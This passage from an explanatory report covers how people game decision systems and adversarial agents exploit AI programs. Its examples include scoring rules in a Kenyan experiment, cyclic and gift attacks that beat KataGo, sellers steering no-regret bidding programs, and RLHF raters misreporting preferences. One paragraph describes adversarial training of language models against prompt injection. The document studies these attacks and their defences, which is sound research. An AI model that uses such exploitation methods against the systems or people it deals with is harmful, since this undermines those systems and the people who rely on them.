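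The 9.3% figure comes from comparing a disclosed strategy-robust rule with a secret standard one, so it applies to a company that now uses a secret standard rule. If a company already used a secret strategy-robust rule, disclosing that rule would raise its error by about 11%.

When the rules were disclosed, the strategy-robust ones made errors 11% smaller than the standard ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the rules were secret, the two kinds performed about equally well. A company can therefore use a strategy-robust rule to protect against a leak, with little or no loss of accuracy while the rule stays secret.

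Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could hurt a rule designed to anticipate gaming, but in Kenya it helped. One likely reason is that the Kenyan rules paid a little more for each rewarded action, so someone who guessed slightly wrong lost only a few cents, whereas a person who fell just short in the loan simulation got nothing. The Kenyan participants also had little chance to learn a secret rule, because each offer lasted less than a week and nobody who had seen the rule for a type later faced a secret one for the same type. Secrecy would probably have helped less if participants had had months to compare results.

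### How far the Kenyan results reach

The rules in the experiment were simple and predicted some characteristics poorly. Phone behaviour explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate. Taken alone, the income results showed no clear difference between the two kinds of disclosed rule. The researchers also favoured characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, and they acknowledge that these may be unusually sensitive to gaming. Some of the deployed rules contained small mistakes, although the median one was still expected to achieve 90% of the improvement available from the corrected method.

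A simpler remedy, limiting a standard rule to behaviours that are hard to game, might work nearly as well as a strategy-robust rule. Björkegren and colleagues used their estimated costs to predict the effect of keeping only the half of behaviours that were hardest to game. For income, this reduced the predicted error under disclosure from 3.88 dollars to 3.60, compared with 3.59 for the strategy-robust rule. For intelligence, it did not help, because it also removed useful information.

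The stakes were also small, with payments averaging about 4 dollars a week. That was close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but far less than a mortgage or a job is worth. Larger rewards could attract people who game scores for a living, like the man with 30 SIM cards. A formula based on how ordinary users respond to a few cents may not predict how such people would behave.

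Even at these stakes, the model was much better at ranking rules than at predicting how much damage gaming would do. It predicted an error of 7.78 dollars for the disclosed standard rules, but the actual error was 4.64. For the strategy-robust rules, it predicted 4.02, close to the actual 4.13. The researchers conclude that rough cost estimates may be enough to steer a company away from the rules most open to gaming. They also asked 171 people, including some experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, and the guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules based on these guesses still made predictions of income much more robust, but not predictions of intelligence.

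The ease of gaming can also change. A cheaper phone plan makes calls easier to fake, and an app that sends texts automatically could make faking texts almost effortless. In the lender example, a weight of 0.59 is best when s is 1. If gaming skill came to vary three times as much (s = 3), the same weight would produce an error of 1.26, which is worse than ignoring the score. If the lender had instead prepared for s = 3 and s turned out to be 1, its error would be 0.46, compared with the 0.29 it could have achieved. A lender that is unsure how easy gaming will become is therefore safer overestimating the ease than underestimating it.

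## Exploiting a fixed strategy: the evidence from Go

A program that bargains, bids or plays a board game makes many decisions in a row, and its opponent can respond to each one, whereas a scoring rule makes only one decision about each applicant. If the program's strategy stays fixed, an opponent can practise against it until they find a sequence of moves that the program handles badly. Researchers have studied this most closely in the board game Go, where programs far stronger than any human have lost to opponents that amateurs can beat.

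### How much a best response can win

Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy than it would against optimal play. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it for two-player zero-sum games. In the symbols used earlier for an owner's loss, the definition is

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{m\in M}V(\pi,m)-V^*$$

As before, V is the opponent's average payoff from playing m against the program's strategy π. V* is the opponent's average payoff when both sides play optimally. Because the game is zero-sum, exploitability is also how much less the program's owner averages than under optimal play.

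Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors for one point a round, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0 |
| Always plays rock | 0 |
| Always plays scissors | −0.25 |
| Always plays paper | +0.25 |

A player who always chooses paper beats the program's rock half the time and loses to its scissors a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.25. No other strategy does better, and V* is 0 in this game, so the program's exploitability is 0.25. Yet the program breaks even over a tournament against all four opponents, and it would finish ahead if the paper player were left out.

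Average results can mislead in the same way when the program has learned its strategy. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a program to play Leduc, a very small version of poker. It lost 0.72 chips a game to a nearly optimal program. An opponent playing the best response to its strategy would have won about 2.39 chips a game, slightly more than a best response would win against a player who acts at random.

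The nearly optimal program won so little because optimal play guards against losses and is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, but only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. Always playing paper would win every round until the opponent noticed and switched to scissors.

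To calculate exploitability exactly, a computer has to work through every situation that can arise. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to work through, so researchers train an opponent against the program and measure how often the opponent wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. Timbers and colleagues consider exploitability alone a poor way to judge a chess or Go program, because a strong program that loses to one very clever line of play can be exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They therefore also look at how much training the opponent needed.

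### Opponents trained to beat one program

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained only to beat one frozen system. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with simulated humanoid robots that play simple sports. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runners and blockers learned by playing against each other, and an ordinary blocker won 47% of the time.

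Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it by trial and error, using less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's own training. The new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the new blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against the ordinary one. Seeing the contorted body was evidently making the runner fall. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the falls.

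This resembles an adversarial example, except that the attacker can change what the runner sees only by moving its own body, as a pedestrian changes a car's camera image by stepping into the road.

Training the runner further against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runner, and the resulting blocker won at least as often as the first one had. It won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the retraining had at least removed the original confusion.

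### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their sports, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, it searches ahead through possible continuations, and the size of this search is measured in visits. KataGo learned mainly by playing huge numbers of games against itself (self-play).

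Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with weak early versions. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The first successful attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won almost on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules that computers use. The researchers added a rule to prevent this, and the attacker then lost its next 1,000 games.

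The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched KataGo, and this one found a weakness in how the program plays. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

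This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting Wang and colleagues judge much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker used only 600 visits per move, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

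Amateurs can beat this attacker because it is a poor Go player in every other respect. Its small group inside the ring is easy to capture, and capturing it in time saves the ring. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no single ranking by strength fits all three results.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and adapted its method. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

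### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. As in adaptive attacks on image classifiers, they trained new attackers against each defended program. The table compares some of their results with Wang and colleagues' original attack. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built from, with that used to train the defender.

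| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
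| | Fresh cyclic | 512 | 81% | Just under 5% |
| | Fresh cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | Just under 5% |
| New architecture | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 10% in the top row is Tseng and colleagues' estimate for the same attacker that Wang and colleagues put at 14%.

#### Training on attack positions

KataGo's developer tried the simplest remedy, which was to train KataGo on the attack. From December 2022, a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. After several months, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a recent version using modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

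The December 2023 version of KataGo had trained for a year on positions from cyclic attacks, but Tseng and colleagues still found two ways to beat it. One was another cyclic attack, and the other was a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life.

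The developer added both attacks to the training positions. By May 2024, the gift attacker's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues responded with another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. They built it by training an older attacker further, using about 0.7% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. Someone who already has a working attack may therefore need very little extra computing power to develop a new one.

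They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so these figures may not describe later versions.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence, iterated adversarial training, automates this contest. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its skill at ordinary Go.

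By the end, the defender could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, provided it used some search. It still lost 42% of games to the ninth-round attacker at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders, as a real opponent probably would. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring. The rings differed in size and in the arrangement of stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, but the defender did not seem to recognise the rings as the same threat.

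The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended version the researchers started from won 66% of games against the defended one.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, which means it combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Its developer suspected that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part. They estimate that the program plays at the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits.

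The transformer lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic attacker at twice that many visits. The attacker's total training was 4.67 times the defender's, because the transformer had trained only briefly and the attacker had already trained for a long time. The retraining alone took about 73% as much computing power as training the defender, a much larger share than in the other attacks. The result shows that changing the network doesn't remove the weakness, but it gives little evidence of how much computing power an attacker would need against a transformer trained as much as KataGo.

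Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help more. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested such a network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, it lost to the original cyclic attacker 23.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional network. However, the researchers did not train a new attacker, and KataGo's other defences also did well against the original one.

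### What the defences achieved

Whether the defences helped depends partly on the definition of "robust", and Tseng and colleagues use three. A program is human-robust if it makes no losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid. In a hypothetical test, an observer with perfect knowledge chooses when a person takes over from the program. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, could consistently turn its defeats into wins. All the defended programs failed, since an amateur can capture the group inside the ring or decline to give away the two stones.

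Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games. Researchers can establish only an upper limit, because someone may find a method that needs less. For a win rate of 50%, this limit is at most the computing power used to train the defender, because an identical copy would win half the time. By this measure, the nine-round defender's robustness at 512 visits was less than 5% of the computing power used to train it.

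Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program overcomes an attack as its search increases. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how quickly extra search helps the program against a fixed copy of itself. Extra search helped less against the strongest attackers than against the copy. But it worked well against the gift attacker and the fresh attacker that played the nine-round defender. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

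An owner could therefore get real protection by combining training with more search. The fresh attacker eventually stopped improving, which had not happened to the original attacker against undefended KataGo. But the protection was incomplete, because the ninth-round attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing power as the defence over their nine rounds. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program, if researchers can find ways to generate attacks with less computing power.

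Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a method for collecting varied weaknesses, tested on a program that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas and groups starting situations by which area the ball is in. For each area, it keeps altering the starting situation and saves those in which the program does worst compared with other programs. One weakness it found involved the offside rule. Tseng and colleagues' attackers, by contrast, mostly kept finding new versions of the ring.

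### Why self-play may leave gaps

In theory, some idealised forms of self-play reach an equilibrium, where neither player's strategy can be exploited in a zero-sum game. Real training stops well short of that. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that neither side would normally create. For example, if it never tries to surround a ring of stones, it won't learn that building one is risky.

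Researchers can look for such gaps in small games where perfect play is known. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained a self-play program on Connect Four and compared its moves with a perfect solver's. The program's moves matched the solver's 78.5% of the time in its own games, but in only 33 of 56 positions reached by random play. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because the solver's score also favours quicker wins.

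Kong and colleagues also studied Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a grid and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. They gave the program the solver's answers during training. On a 10-by-11 board, it then played perfectly in all 60 of its own games but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. A program that makes no mistakes in its own games can therefore still make them in positions an opponent might lead it into.

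Search does not always correct such mistakes, because the network also guides the search. In Timbers and colleagues' attack on a Go program, the network gave a crucial move a very low probability, so the search rarely explored it. The network also wrongly evaluated that move as winning. The program sometimes played the move even when a longer search found that the position was probably lost.

Self-play can't be the whole explanation. Ju and colleagues trained their 19-by-19 Go networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional network still lost 70% of its games to the cyclic attacker. Rings like these are probably rare in human games too. Networks may misjudge any kind of position that is rare in their training games, which would explain both results.

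Self-play does make programs harder to exploit in some games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Opponents trained against an early version won about 1.0 unit per round, but only about 0.25 against versions with more self-play.

Self-play can go in circles, as when a rock-paper-scissors program learns to play paper against its own rock, then scissors against its own paper. *GARIP* (2026) proposes tying each new version of a program to a running average of earlier ones. It tests this in four board games by freezing each trained program and training a new opponent to beat it. The method helped where ordinary self-play went in circles. In a game where self-play did not go in circles, the ordinary method produced the program that was hardest to exploit, though the new opponent still won a quarter of the time.

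### From Go to bargaining and traffic

Go is in some ways an easy setting for building a robust system. The rules allow at most a few hundred moves on each turn, every loss is obvious, and some strategy exists that no opponent can exploit. If a Go program far stronger than any human still has easily exploited weaknesses, an owner should not assume that a capable bargaining agent has none. The method also works beyond Go, since anyone who can practise against an agent whose strategy is fixed can train an opponent to exploit it.

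Repeated rounds of attack and defence also seem useful outside games. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training language models to resist prompt injection while an attacking model learns alongside them. Defenders trained this way improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against fixed attackers. An attacker trained against a single fixed defender worked mainly against that defender. The Go results suggest adding a final test against a new attacker, because KataGo's nine-round defender had also learned to beat its earlier training partners.

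The measure itself applies less well outside zero-sum games, where the opponent's gain is a poor guide to how much the agent's owner loses. If an agent refuses every offer, the counterparty gains nothing, but the owner misses out on good deals. A counterparty may gain a great deal from a bargain that benefits both sides.

Even the best available policy may be exploitable, as with a self-driving car that always stops for pedestrians. Gleave and colleagues noted this problem with driving and chose to study zero-sum games because of it.

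Some attackers want to cause harm even in settings that are not zero-sum. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a company that wants a rival's self-driving cars to crash. They trained bystanders, which took no direct part in the defender's task, to disrupt it in a driving simulator and the video game StarCraft II. The bystanders could not see the defender's payoffs, so the researchers rewarded them for visible damage and delay. In the driving simulator, the bystanders reduced the defender's success rate by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. A driver who only wants to get home sooner has no reason to behave like this, so these figures do not predict what ordinary traffic would do.

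The attacker's access and budget also matter. Tseng and colleagues' attackers could consult the defender's network as often as they liked, and training the fresh attacker against the nine-round defender took the equivalent of 1,401 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. A customer who wants a 40-dollar refund has neither the access nor the budget, and a shop can close her account after a few suspicious claims. But once someone has found a weakness, others can exploit it without repeating the search. The Go expert who beat KataGo learned the cyclic attack by reading game records.

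## Steering a system that keeps learning

The attacks on KataGo worked because its strategy stayed fixed while an opponent practised against it. A system that keeps learning can abandon a strategy that has started to lose, but an opponent who knows its update rule can choose moves that influence how it behaves later. This problem develops slowly for a lender that occasionally retrains its scoring rule, and much faster for programs that adjust after every round of a repeated game, such as those that bid for advertising space.

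### Regret and mean-based learners

Suppose a program picks one of several actions in each round, then finds out what each of the others would have paid. Its regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout:

$$\text{regret}=\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)$$

Here aₜ is the opponent's move in round t, bₜ is the program's action and u is the program's payoff. A no-regret learner is a rule whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. The formula takes the opponent's moves as given, whereas Stackelberg regret accounts for the possibility that the opponent would have moved differently against a different program.

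A popular no-regret rule called exponential weights plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's total payoff so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the subject, gives a bound on the rule's regret. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, average regret per round is at most 0.07 over 1,000 rounds and 0.002 over a million. The rule has to randomise because an opponent who could predict every action could always give the chosen action a payoff of zero.

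Exponential weights is also mean-based, meaning it rarely plays an action whose total payoff is well below the highest total so far. Many other standard learning rules are mean-based too. An opponent who tracks the totals can therefore predict fairly well what such a learner will do next.

### Steering a learner that has no regret

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) constructed a game in which this predictability is valuable. The opponent chooses Up or Down, and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. One of the payoffs is a small positive number, set here at 0.1.

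| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | opponent 0, learner 0.1 | opponent −2, learner −1 | opponent −2, learner 0 |
| Down | opponent 0, learner −1 | opponent −2, learner 1 | opponent 2, learner 0 |

The opponent wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but it can at best break even by committing to a fixed mixture of Up and Down. If it plays Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2 per round. If it plays Down less than about 9% of the time, the learner chooses Left and the opponent gets 0. Between these thresholds, the learner chooses Right, but the opponent plays Up too often to profit.

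Suppose the opponent plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. For simplicity, assume that the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. Exponential weights would switch more gradually, with much the same result in a long game. The table shows what the learner would have earned by playing each action from the start.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next action |
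|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

The learner plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each of them, for a total of 900. That averages 0.9 per round over the whole game, and the average approaches 1 as the small payoff approaches zero. Middle is the better reply to Down, but the 500 rounds of Up put it so far behind that it catches up only as the game ends.

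The learner ends with no regret. It gained 50 in the first half, lost 50 before it switched and then earned nothing, for a total of 0. Playing Middle or Right throughout would also have earned 0, and playing Left throughout would have lost 450. The steering leaves the learner little or no worse off, since it would have averaged between 0 and 0.1 per round if the opponent had committed to one of its best fixed mixtures.

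### Why swap regret prevents it

Swap regret holds the learner to a stricter standard. It is the most that the learner could have gained by replacing each action, wherever it played it, with some other action:

$$\text{swap regret}=\max_{\varphi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,\varphi(b_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)$$

The function φ lists the replacements, for example "Middle instead of Right, and no other changes". Middle would have earned the learner 1 in each of the 450 rounds when it played Right. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450, although its ordinary regret is zero.

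A learner can avoid swap regret by keeping a separate set of totals for each action it plays. As Hartline explains, such a learner starts a new set of totals when it switches to Right. The opponent is now playing only Down, so Middle immediately looks better, and once the learner switches to Middle, the opponent loses 2 per round.

Deng and colleagues prove that this protection holds in every game with a finite number of actions. In the rounds when the learner played Right, the opponent's moves amount to some mixture of Up and Down. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right is close to a best response to that mixture, so the opponent could have earned about as much by committing to the mixture from the start. The same is true of the learner's other actions, so steering gains the opponent nothing in the long run.

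Reaching the long run may take many rounds. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner's actions have such similar payoffs that mistakes that barely hurt the learner greatly benefit the opponent. If the better action's payoff is only 0.01 higher, an average swap regret of 0.005 can let an opponent who would otherwise get 0 gain 0.5 per round.

Deng and colleagues prove that steering an ordinary no-regret learner gains no more than committing to a fixed strategy if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. The crockery shop has two actions, paying a claim at once or checking it, so customers would gain nothing extra by varying their rate of false claims over time. But the shop still loses more if it learns from past claims instead of committing to a rule, because it gives up its position as leader. Customers acting together could overstate slightly less than a quarter of their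 claims, so that paying at once always looked a little cheaper than checking. The shop would learn to pay at once and would lose almost 10 dollars per claim, instead of the 5.10 it loses when it commits to checking 51% of claims.

### A seller who takes the buyer's whole gain

Steering can also cost the learner a lot of money. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer with a mean-based bidding program. In their example, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter of them and a dollar in the rest. The program is given the value before it bids and learns separately for each value.

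Over 1,200 rounds, the items are worth 600 dollars to the buyer. A seller who charges a fixed price can earn at most 300 dollars. Suppose the seller instead gives the item to the buyer whenever the program bids a dollar, charges nothing for the first 600 rounds and then charges the full dollar. By round 600, bidding a dollar has an excellent record at every value:

- When the item is worth a dollar, the program never loses by bidding, so it carries on to the end.
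- When it is worth 50 cents, the program now loses 50 cents per purchase, but it takes the whole second half to use up its earlier gains.
- When it is worth 25 cents, the program loses 75 cents per purchase and stops after round 800.

The seller earns 400 dollars and the buyer gains 150 dollars. The buyer would have gained 300 dollars by taking the free items and then stopping. Yet the program has no regret, because at each value no single bid would have done better over the whole game.

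With a longer menu of bids, the seller can time the free and expensive periods so that the buyer pays nearly the full 600 dollars and gains almost nothing. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to several buyers, with an auction that raises almost as much as the item is worth to the buyer who values it most.

A bidding program may keep paying a dollar for something worth 50 cents. Braverman and colleagues argue that we can see the mistake only because we know the seller's plan. The program can't distinguish a permanent rise in prices from a temporary one, and if it reacted strongly to every temporary rise, it would have other problems.

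This scheme works only if the program considers bidding more than the item is worth, which never makes sense in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. But the seller can still profit there by lowering the reserve price, the smallest bid it will accept, partway through a series of auctions. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) gives an example in which no fixed price earns the seller more than an eighth of a dollar per auction. The seller sets the reserve at a quarter of a dollar for the first half of the auctions and an eighth for the second. When the item is worth half a dollar or more, a mean-based program keeps bidding a quarter to the end, because that bid has the better record over all the auctions so far. The seller earns at least 12.5% more than it would with the best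 fixed price.

### Bidding programs that are harder to steer

Braverman and colleagues proposed a program that compares its results at each value with what it would have earned by copying its own behaviour at lower values. For example, when the item was worth 50 cents, it would have done better to copy its 25-cent bidding, which stopped at round 800. Against this program, the seller can do no better in the long run than charging the best fixed price. But the program learns slowly. According to Kumar and colleagues, its regret grows as T to the power 7/8, while the regret of other bidding programs grows as the square root of T. Over a million auctions, leaving out constant factors, the regret is about 178,000 compared with 1,000.

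Kumar and colleagues found that a simple method called online gradient ascent avoids this trade-off. For each possible amount, their program tracks the probability that it will bid at least that much. After each auction, it learns the smallest bid that would have won, then becomes slightly more likely to bid at least that amount and slightly less likely to bid more.

How easily a seller can steer the program depends heavily on what it does when an update would push a probability outside its permitted range. Gradient ascent immediately pulls the probability back to the limit and discards the excess. A closely related method keeps the excess in a running total, so it has to work through a long history before it can change direction. This makes it mean-based and easy to steer. In the reserve-price example, gradient ascent soon lowers its bids to an eighth and the seller gains nothing. Kumar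 and colleagues prove that over T auctions with K possible bids above zero, the seller earns at most √(2KT) more than with the best fixed price. With 100 possible bids and a million auctions, that is about 1.4% of the item's highest possible value per auction.

Two later papers show that methods other than gradient ascent also work. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any no-regret learner, including exponential weights, can be made robust by changing its feedback. Instead of the profit from each bid, the learner receives the effect on its profit of making that bid slightly more likely. The guarantee covers many bidders and holds even if the auctioneer changes the format every round, as long as higher bids never reduce the chance of winning and a bid of zero never costs anything. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic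 Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a single buyer. It also presents a program that keeps the seller's total extra revenue below a constant, however many auctions there are.

These papers use "strategic robustness" to mean a cap on the seller's revenue, not on the buyer's loss. Cai and colleagues point out that a program that always bids zero satisfies this definition perfectly, although it may win almost nothing. In another of their examples, the buyer does better than any fixed bidding strategy would have done, but the seller still earns more than the best fixed price would bring in. A buyer therefore needs a guarantee of low regret as well as a cap on the seller's revenue.

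### Other games and groups of learners

Gradient ascent resists steering in auctions without explicitly controlling swap regret, but a program that must resist steering in every game has to control it. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) explains that in simple repeated games, the learners that no opponent can steer are exactly those without swap regret. The paper uses a new kind of regret to extend the idea to games with private information or several moves in sequence, such as bargaining and poker. An efficient program can guarantee that this regret stays low, even though calculating it from a given record of play is NP-hard.

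*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) shows that, in the long run, no other algorithm does at least as well against every opponent, and clearly better against some, as a learner that meets this stricter standard of no swap regret. Exponential weights can be improved on in this way.

Protecting several learners at once is harder. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider independent sellers whose pricing programs face the owner of an online marketplace. The owner may still be able to steer the programs as a group even if each one avoids swap regret, because they can't coordinate their random choices. Sharing those choices would solve the problem, but competitors may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they can share. The paper gives programs that are safe together without sharing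 anything. But these programs must compute an equilibrium in every round, and the paper proves that no fast method exists for games in general unless a widely held assumption about computing is wrong.

Opponents also face computing limits. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that unless P = NP, no fast method can find a nearly optimal way to steer a mean-based learner in every game. This gives the learner's owner limited protection, because an opponent doesn't need the best possible plan. The schemes described above consist of one well-timed change.

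The evidence from real markets is indirect. Braverman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Nekipelov and others, which found that the behaviour of most advertisers on Microsoft's Bing was consistent with no-regret learning. Kumar and colleagues note that advertising platforms often know how their customers' bidding programs work, and sometimes supply them, which gives the platforms an opportunity to steer those programs. Braverman and colleagues offer only anecdotes to suggest that sellers do this. Reserve prices reportedly change over time in auctions with a single bidder, but sellers could have other reasons for changing them.

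### People who exaggerate their ratings

An advertiser can also steer her own bidding program by giving it false information. In the reserve-price example, an advertiser who values a slot at more than 50 cents would do better to tell a mean-based program that it is worth about 25 cents, because the program would then switch to the cheaper bid much sooner. Kumar and colleagues prove that gradient ascent removes almost all of the incentive to misreport.

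People who rate a language model's answers may have a similar incentive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters say which of two answers they prefer. The developer fits a reward model to these comparisons, then trains the language model to give answers that score highly.

Suppose five people compare three styles of answer, and each person judges every pair. Three of them prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to A and A to C. Style A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none, so a reward model fitted to this data ranks A highest. If the two people who like B falsely say that C is better than A, then A wins only 6 comparisons and B ranks highest with 7. Adding up wins like this is called a Borda count. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and others showed in 2024 that ordinary preference learning can amount to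 a Borda count, and so can reward raters who misreport.

Exaggeration also works on a numerical scale. Suppose five raters want a model's formality set at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, and the developer uses the average, which is 5. The rater who wants 6 can report 10 instead and raise the average to 5.8.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) simulated groups that wanted different things from the same language model, Llama-2 7B, and found that a group could benefit by misreporting its preferences. Because the groups were simulated, the experiments don't show how often real raters do this.

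### Making honest ratings the best choice

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defines an approximate version, in which raters can gain only a little by lying.

On a single scale, the developer can use the median instead of the average. The median of the five formality ratings is 4, and the rater who wants 6 can't raise it by reporting 10. But the median ignores how many people are far from it. If three raters want 0 and two want 10, the median is 0, which gives the majority exactly what they want and the minority nothing, whereas the average would be 4.

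Most answers differ in more than one respect, which leaves fewer strategyproof methods to choose from. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example, in which the developer picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is picked, and then it decides everything. But this method can miss a good compromise. Suppose ten raters each value their own favourite version of a model at 1 and the other nine favourites at 0, and all of them value a compromise version at 0.9. Random dictatorship gives each rater 0.1 on average, a ninth of what the compromise would give.

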